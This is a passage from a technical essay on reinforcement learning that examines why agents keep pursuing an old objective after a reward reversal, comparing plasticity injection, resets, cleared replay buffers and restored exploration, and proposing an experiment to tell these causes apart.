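After the reward swap, an agent may keep collecting red fruit because its network cannot fit the new values, because its policy no longer selects blue fruit, or because its replay buffer is full of old rewards. To find the cause, an experimenter can copy the agent at the swap, change one thing about the copy, and see whether it adapts faster than the original. This test identifies the cause only if the change affects just one of the three. Emptying the buffer comes close, because it leaves the weights and the policy as they were. Restoring the network's ability to learn without also changing the agent's behavior is harder.

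### Adding fresh weights without changing the predictions

*Plasticity injection* is one way to tell the explanations apart. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues introduced it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) for agents that learn values. They divide the network into an *encoder*, the early layers that turn a game screen into features, and a *head*, the remaining layers that turn features into values.

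The experimenter freezes the weights of the old head, adds a new head with random weights, and adds an exact copy of the new head, which stays frozen. From then on, the agent's prediction is

$$Q(x) = \underbrace{h_{\theta}(x)}_{\text{old head, frozen}} + \underbrace{h_{\theta'_1}(x)}_{\text{new head, trained}} - \underbrace{h_{\theta'_2}(x)}_{\text{copy of new head, frozen}},$$

where x stands for the features from the encoder. At the moment of injection, the new head and its copy have the same weights, so their outputs cancel and every prediction stays the same. Suppose the old head gives red fruit a value of +1 and the new head happens to output 0.3. The prediction is 1 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 1, as before. The agent makes the same choices and collects the same data until training changes the new head or the encoder. The number of trainable weights also stays the same, so the agent does not gain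 simply by having more weights to adjust.

Injection does not erase the old objective. After the swap, the frozen head still contributes +1 for red, so the new head has to move from 0.3 to −1.7, a change of 2, to bring the prediction down to −1. A fresh network starting near 0 needs a change of only 1. Even a successful injection may therefore leave the agent slightly behind a fresh one, so the right comparison is with an untreated copy of the same agent.

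### Atari games in which injection helped

Nikishin and colleagues first showed the problem in a setting without exploration. They trained an agent on the Atari game Up n Down for 200 million frames and saved its policy every 10 million. For each saved policy, they collected game states and computed the returns that followed. They then trained a separate network to predict these returns for each policy in turn, with 1,000 iterations per policy. The network took longer to reduce its error with each new policy. When they reinitialised the network before each policy, it fitted the returns for all of them.

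The second network chose no actions, and each stage used only its own data, so neither poor exploration nor data from earlier stages could have slowed its learning. But the reward function stayed the same, and the targets changed because the policy improved, which is a milder change than reversing the reward.

They then tested injection on Double DQN in 57 Atari games. Each agent trained for 200 million frames, usually with one injection after 50 million, and each result came from three runs. Four games illustrate the different outcomes.

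| Game | Without injection | With injection | Interpretation by Nikishin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Score stopped rising | Final return doubled | Network lost plasticity at around 25 million frames |
| Space Invaders | Score kept rising, but more slowly | Faster improvement late in training | Effects began at around 100 million frames |
| Assault | Score stopped rising | No gain | Agent failed to explore |
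| Robotank | Score rose normally | No gain | No sign of plasticity loss |

Injecting plasticity at 25, 50 or 100 million frames gave an estimate of when the agent lost it. In Space Invaders, the timing made no difference to the later gain, so the agent probably did not lose plasticity until about 100 million frames.

In Assault, enemies appear only above the player's ship until the score reaches about 2,800, and then they also come from the left and right. The agent had learned that shooting sideways was useless, and it kept shooting upwards when that was no longer enough. A designer sees something similar after a reward change, when an action that was once worthless starts to matter. Nikishin and colleagues explained the agent's failure this way after watching a recording of a strong player. They did not test the explanation by making the agent act more randomly and checking whether it then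 got past 2,800.

Across all 57 games, they judged by eye that injection gave a consistent improvement in 12, a minor one in 18, a negligible effect in 24 and a negative one in 3. The gains were larger with more updates per step and higher learning rates, and smaller with larger networks. Earlier work links those settings to plasticity loss, which supports their view that injection helped by restoring plasticity. Resetting only the optimiser's running averages had little effect, so most of the benefit came from the new weights. They still call lost plasticity their best interpretation, because nobody can measure it directly.

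### Why a failed injection proves less

If injection improves the agent's score, that is good evidence that the network was holding the agent back. A lack of improvement is weaker evidence that the network was not the problem, because injection renews only the head. If the encoder no longer distinguishes large fruit from small, and the new reward depends on size, a new head cannot supply the missing information. Renewing the encoder too doesn't solve this. When Nikishin and colleagues tried it, the agent scored worse than with the other versions of injection, probably because it had to learn its features from scratch.

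Injection can also fail to help PPO agents that have lost something a new network could restore. Juliani and Ash trained PPO agents in a grid much like the fruit grid, where blue jewels earned +1 and red ones −1. They kept the rewards fixed, but after each round of training they shuffled the pixels, replaced the mazes or added new ones. Injection did worse than no treatment under all three changes, while resetting the whole network did clearly better than no treatment when they shuffled the pixels or replaced the mazes.

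The design of the agent may explain the failure. Juliani and Ash injected only the final layers, which output the policy and the values, and later merged the three sets of weights into one. That merging is exact only if each head is a single linear layer with some weight matrix W. In that case, the three heads together compute

$$Wx + W_1x - W_2x = (W + W_1 - W_2)\,x.$$

A gradient step on W₁ changes this sum exactly as the same step on W would have, so injection adds no new ability to learn when the head is linear. Nikishin and colleagues used a head with two layers and a nonlinearity between them, where the new weights do add some. Juliani and Ash also describe blocking the gradient in the frozen layers. If that keeps the gradient from reaching the encoder through those layers, the encoder learns only through a random new layer, which might explain why the treated agents did worse than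 untreated ones.

Sometimes fresh weights don't help because lost plasticity is not the problem. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) tested a true reversal of the reward. Their agent moved through four rooms and earned +1 for reaching a green box and −1 for a yellow one. The rewards then swapped, and the agent went through the pair of tasks twice while the floor became more or less slippery. In a separate set of tasks, simulated robots had to walk or run while their mass drifted.

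Across these settings, methods that protect what the network has learned did better than methods that renew its weights. On a walking humanoid, an injection halfway through training did worse than protecting the old weights. Chua and colleagues conclude that the decline came more from instability than from insufficient plasticity. Their result may not apply to a single late correction of the reward, because in the four rooms the old objective comes back, which favors an agent that remembers it. The drifting floor also makes it hard to tell how much of any effect came from the reversal.

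### Why recovery after a reset is ambiguous

Resetting the weights is simpler than injecting new ones, and it often restores learning. But it also removes the old policy, so it addresses two possible causes at once.

After 1,000 units of training on red, the agent with one choice and a single stored preference took eleven times as long as a fresh agent to switch to blue, although its one weight worked perfectly. Injection would leave its preference, and therefore the delay, unchanged. A reset would return it to even odds and make it as fast as a fresh agent. An experimenter who saw this elevenfold speedup could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network had lost plasticity.

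Nikishin and colleagues make the same point about resets in general. A reset abruptly changes the agent's predictions, which lowers its performance for a while and changes how it explores. The old-objective score also no longer measures persistence after a reset, because it falls to about 0 before the agent has learned anything about the new reward.

A reset may also help because it discards runaway value estimates along with weights that have lost plasticity. In Bordne and Biedenkapp's experiments, resets and similar methods made SAC more robust on two of three simulated robot tasks, and their advantage grew with the noise in the observations. Unstable value learning also caused failures in the noisiest settings, so an improvement there would not show whether the problem had been the value estimates or the loss of plasticity.

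A reset agent relearns the old objective if its replay buffer still holds mostly old rewards, so a reset may fail because of the buffer even when the network is fine.

### Two networks that take turns

Maheshwari and colleagues designed AltNet to keep the benefits of resets without the drop in performance. It has two networks that share a replay buffer. One acts in the environment while the other only learns from the buffer. At fixed intervals, the networks swap roles, and AltNet resets the one that was acting. The reset network then trains until the next swap, so it never controls the agent while untrained.

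Over a million training steps on each of four simulated robot tasks, AltNet with SAC averaged about 38% more return than plain SAC and 12% more than ordinary resets. Reducing the buffer from 1 million records to 400,000 made AltNet noticeably worse, and so did stopping the resets after 400,000 steps. Combined with PPO on the ant for 10 million steps, AltNet reached nearly twice PPO's performance and kept it. Performance collapsed with ordinary resets because PPO has no buffer to relearn from.

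None of these tasks changed the reward, and a designer who used AltNet after the fruit swap could be badly misled. With one update per step, AltNet's two networks trade roles every 100,000 steps. Suppose a handover coincides with the swap, the buffer holds a million records, and the agent eats both colours equally often. At the next handover, only a tenth of the records are new, and the average stored reward for red is still 0.8. The network that takes over will still prefer red, even though it has never acted under the old reward. The average reaches 0 only at the fifth handover, after 500,000 steps.

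The design could still serve as a diagnostic test. At the swap, the experimenter would empty the buffer, leave the old agent in control, and train both its network and a fresh one on the records it collects. If the fresh network learned to value blue above red and the old one did not, the problem would lie in the old network, because the same data were enough for the fresh one. If neither learned it, the old agent had probably collected too few records of blue for any network to learn from. This second conclusion would be less certain, because the fresh network never acts and so cannot collect the data that would correct its own overestimates. Maheshwari and colleagues did not use AltNet this way.

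### Exploration bonuses as a constantly changing reward

Some agents face a reward change at almost every step. Designers often add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, and the bonus shrinks as the agent becomes familiar with them. A corridor that once earned a large bonus may later earn almost nothing, even though it has not changed.

Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, studied such an agent, called DEVOTE. They write that lost plasticity can leave its policy to "act on a stale objective" and stop reaching informative states. Their remedy is a soft reset, which moves the weights part of the way towards a new random set:

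$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,\theta + \lambda\,\theta_0.$$

θ₀ is the new random set of weights and λ is the strength of the reset. If no learning happened in between, ten resets would leave about 0.1% of the original weights with λ at 0.5 and about 35% with λ at 0.1.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested reset strengths from 0 to 0.75 in a U-shaped maze where the bonus was the only reward. The agents trained for 4 million steps, with five runs per strength and a soft reset every 50,000 steps. Stronger resets led the agents to explore more of the maze. In the individual runs that the researchers mapped, the agent with resets moved into the other arm, while the agent without them stayed in the part it had already explored.

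This looks like persistence, but old novelty bonuses in the buffer are not the cause, because the agent recomputes the bonus from its current networks each time it learns from a record. The other two possible causes are harder to separate. The soft resets changed both the network that predicts future novelty and the exploring policy, so they may have restored the networks' ability to learn, or they may have disturbed a policy that had settled into a routine. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that the share of dormant units grew without resets. But a moderate reset strength could bring that share close to zero while the agent still explored too little, so dormant units do not fully explain the failure. An injection into the same two networks would have helped to separate the two causes, because it would have left the policy's behaviour intact.

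Juliani and Ash found a similar benefit in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the agent must cross several rooms before it earns much reward. They trained PPO with an exploration bonus 20 times with each method. Agents scored higher when the researchers mixed a tiny amount of random weights into the network at every step, or kept the weights close to their starting values. Each new room also shows the agent new images, so the changing bonus may not have been the main difficulty.

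### Redirecting an agent by moving a few weights

An experiment in Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, suggests that a long-trained agent can be slow to adopt a new objective even when most of its network does not have to change. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes an agent with about 5 million weights, trained with PPO for 1 billion steps. In the normal game, the agent earns rewards for achievements such as gathering resources and crafting tools.

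The researcher then trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, each on a different one of 12 narrow rewards, such as killing cows, making torches, mining coal or placing stone on water. A penalty discouraged changes to the weights. Afterwards, the researcher moved only the weights that had changed most into the original agent.

Moving between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights (0.01% to 1%) from the fully retrained copy into the original agent was enough to make it score as well as the copy on the new reward. Across five retraining runs with different random seeds, many of the same weights changed. Moving the weights for two rewards at once mostly produced an agent that pursued both.

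These results show that the agent could still be redirected after a billion steps of earlier training, with most of its network left unchanged. This is consistent with the features still working and only a small part of the network having to learn something new. It also suggests that small weight changes may not be a reliable sign of lost plasticity. For the agent that Abbas and colleagues rotated through Atari games, the large remaining error is stronger evidence of lost plasticity than the small weight changes.

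The experiment shows little about how fast the agent adapted. Finding the weights that must change can take a lot of training even when there are few of them, and here the researcher used 50 million steps to find a few thousand. The penalty on changes may also have concentrated the learning in fewer weights than ordinary retraining would. The experiment didn't include a fresh agent trained only on the new rewards, so we can't tell whether the earlier training helped or slowed the agent. Every copy had the same billion steps of earlier training, so we also can't tell whether ten times as much would have made a difference.

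The new rewards were also compatible with the old objective. Most were for something already useful in the normal game, and none penalised the agent's earlier behaviour. The researcher measured each agent on its new reward but did not report how well it still did on the original one. One agent pursued two new goals at once, which suggests that new preferences can exist alongside others, so an agent might take up cow hunting and keep much of its old behaviour. A reversed reward would require it to give up some of that behaviour.

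The researcher also looked for a goal inside the network by testing whether its activations predicted which achievement or item the agent would go for next. The activations predicted this no better than the raw game observation did, and pushing them in the corresponding directions did not change the agent's goal. The researcher concludes that the agent has reflexes for particular goals, which training can partly retarget, rather than a general ability to plan towards any goal.

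### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the expected effect of each intervention on adaptation time, compared with an untreated copy of the same agent. The full reset replaces every weight but keeps the buffer.

| Cause of the delay | Plasticity injection | Restored randomness | Cleared buffer | Full reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network cannot fit new targets | Faster, if the damage is in the head | Little change in most agents | Little change | Faster, after an initial drop |
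| Policy no longer tries other actions | Little change | Faster | Little change | Faster, if the new network acts more randomly |
| Buffer still holds old rewards | Little change | Slightly faster at most | Faster | Little change, because the agent relearns the old objective |
| Only ordinary unlearning | Little change | Little change | Little change | Faster or slower, depending on the value of the old skills |

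The last row covers a healthy agent that only has old values to correct. It matters because a reset can speed up this agent too, by removing values it would have had to unlearn, or slow it down, by removing skills it could have reused.

Restoring randomness is a poor test for PPO robots because a wider spread of actions also makes the network easier to train, as Grieco and colleagues showed. A recovery could therefore support either of the first two rows. Also testing injection helps separate them because it does not change the spread of actions. If injection speeds up adaptation without extra randomness, the network was at least part of the problem.

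Clearing the replay buffer can also mislead in the opposite direction, because training hard on the few records collected afterward can itself damage the network, as in the primacy-bias experiments. Keeping the stored records and recomputing their rewards avoids this.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies applied all four interventions after a reward change. An experimenter could add all four to the fruit-grid experiment described earlier, in which agents train for different lengths of time before a single swap.

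Before the swap, red would be worth +2 and blue −1. Afterwards, red would be worth −1 and blue +2. With R red and B blue fruits collected, the two returns are

$$J_{\text{old}} = 2R - B, \qquad J_{\text{new}} = 2B - R.$$

The old and new scores sum to the number of fruits collected, and their difference is 3(R − B), so the old score adds information that it would not add with the original values of +1 and −1.

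The experimenter would train ten DQN agents for 100 million steps on the old reward and save each one after 100,000 steps, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million. Saving along the way means that only ten long runs are necessary. Each saved agent would then yield five copies, all of which would face the swapped reward:

1. an untreated copy;
2. a copy with plasticity injection;
3. a copy that restarts the exploration schedule of a new agent;
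4. a copy with an emptied buffer;
5. a copy with entirely new weights and the old buffer.

That makes 200 runs after the swap. Two groups of fresh agents would train only on the new reward, one with the usual exploration schedule and one with the low randomness of a long-trained agent, so that each copy has a fair comparison. A copy with new weights, an empty buffer and a restarted schedule would be a fresh agent, so it needs no runs of its own.

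Some copies should also receive each treatment while the reward stays the same. Plasticity injection improved scores in many Atari games without any reward change, so a gain after the swap might be unrelated to the new objective. The experimenter would count only how much more the treatment helps when the reward changes than when it stays the same.

Every 10,000 steps, the experimenter would freeze the weights, run test episodes and record the return under both the old and new rewards. Persistence is how long a copy's old-reward return takes to fall below half its value before the swap. Adaptation time is how long its new-reward return takes to reach 90% of a fresh agent's final return. The experimenter would also report the share of copies that never reach that 90% threshold.

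The most informative result would be how the ratio of adaptation times changes with prior training length under each treatment. Suppose, for example, that after the four training lengths the untreated copies take 0.8, 1.2, 3 and 8 times as long to adapt as fresh agents. If the injected copies stay near 1 at all four lengths, the growing delay comes from the network. If the delay disappears only when the copies explore more, it comes from the policy. Emptying a buffer of a million records could shorten the delay at every length, but old records could not explain growth in the delay after the buffer fills at 1 million steps.

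If each treatment removes only part of the delay, the experimenter would need to combine them in pairs. If injection, extra randomness and an empty buffer all fail but a full reset works, the damage is probably in the encoder, or the agent has only been unlearning its old values. Testing how well the saved network fits random targets would help distinguish these two explanations.

The same design would work for PPO with one fewer copy, since PPO has no replay buffer to empty. PPO agents also need a different way of restoring randomness. In the fruit grid, where the agent chooses among a few moves, the experimenter could divide the policy's output weights by a constant greater than 1, which would make its choices more random without changing how it ranks the moves.

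Both scores would show what the agent was doing during the delay. If an untreated copy kept its old score high for 20 million steps while an injected copy of the same agent stopped seeking red fruit within 1 million, that would be direct evidence that lost plasticity can keep an agent on its old objective. If both of the untreated copy's scores instead fell while it wandered the grid, and injection prevented the fall, lost plasticity would have caused poor fit.
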